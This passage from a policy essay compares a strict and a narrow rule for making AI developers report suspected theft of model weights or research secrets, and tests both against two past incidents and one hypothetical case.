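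Even this narrower rule would give investigators the names of some innocent employees. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. A first report should therefore describe the evidence and leave out anyone's nationality, and the company should name a suspect only if investigators ask.

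Gillibrand's bill is the most detailed attempt so far to cover stolen research. It would make the Pentagon's AI suppliers report attempts by foreign adversaries to obtain sensitive information or intellectual property, including through insiders and people who hide their affiliations. But a company often cannot tell at first whether a foreign government is involved. OpenAI judged that its 2023 hacker was a private individual, so it could have argued that a rule like this did not apply.

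A report does not need to reveal the secret. The company could give the register number, the type of method and a rough value, and show officials the details on its own premises if they needed them. The FRONTIER Act allows developers to impose similar conditions on auditors, including limits on taking notes and removing documents. Under Moran's bill, a company would not give up trade-secret protection by submitting a report. Some risk would remain, because a spy who read about the theft of a valuable training method would learn that the method existed.

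### Two model rules

The following strict rule combines the stronger options:

1. A developer must report if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone, without permission, has opened or copied a frontier model's weights, used a model not on general release, or taken a registered research secret.
2. The first report goes to a single national office within 72 hours. The clock starts when any member of the security staff has those grounds, or when the records required below provide them.
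3. Hosts and vendors with such grounds must tell the developer within 24 hours.
4. The developer must keep access and traffic records for three years, undergo four staged thefts a year and send a signed statement every quarter.
5. The office publishes the developer's name and a short account after 180 days, unless the developer has ruled out the incident or the office gives Congress written reasons for delay.
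6. Nobody may use a report sent on time as evidence against the developer.

The narrow rule is closer to what the industry might accept:

1. A developer must report if it concludes that someone has probably copied, without permission, enough of a frontier model's weights to run it.
2. It must tell the same office, in confidence, within seven days of reaching that conclusion.
3. The office publishes only the number of reports it receives each year.
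4. Nobody may use the report as evidence against the developer, and fines apply only to companies that knowingly withhold one.

Two real incidents and a hypothetical one show how differently these rules would work. In the hypothetical case, a developer's security staff find on Monday 1 March 2027 that an engineer's account read a full set of weights at night and that 600 gigabytes then went to an unknown address. The engineer denies involvement. After three months, investigators have examined all the available evidence and put the chance of a theft at 40%.

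| Incident | Strict rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Report by early May 2023 at the latest, if the hacker took a registered secret | No report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Report by about 24 April, or by 10 April if the records showed the access on the first day | No report |
| Suspected copying, March 2027 | Report by Thursday 4 March | No report |

OpenAI's executives told staff about the forum breach at a meeting in April 2023, so under the strict rule the government would have heard within days of that meeting at the latest. The public would have heard by about the end of October, eight months before the New York Times reported the breach. OpenAI could have argued that nothing on the forum belonged on the register, but that would have been difficult because the hacker took details of how the company designs its AI.

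The strict rule might have achieved little in the Mythos case. If Anthropic first heard of the access from Bloomberg, its report would have reached the government about three days after the article. The requirements on vendors and records are more promising because they might have alerted Anthropic during the two weeks before the article. The narrow rule would not cover the incident because nobody copied the weights. This exclusion is defensible, since Anthropic could end the group's access.

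The narrow rule is hardest to defend in the third case. The developer never has to report, because its estimate never passes 50%, and it would have no duty even if it had stopped investigating after a day. Under the strict rule, officials would learn of the incident while the evidence was fresh, and could check whether other developers had sent data to the same address. But the company's name would become public on 31 August for a theft that probably never happened. A better rule would keep the strict rule's trigger and 72-hour deadline, but make the company's name public only once a theft seemed more likely than not.
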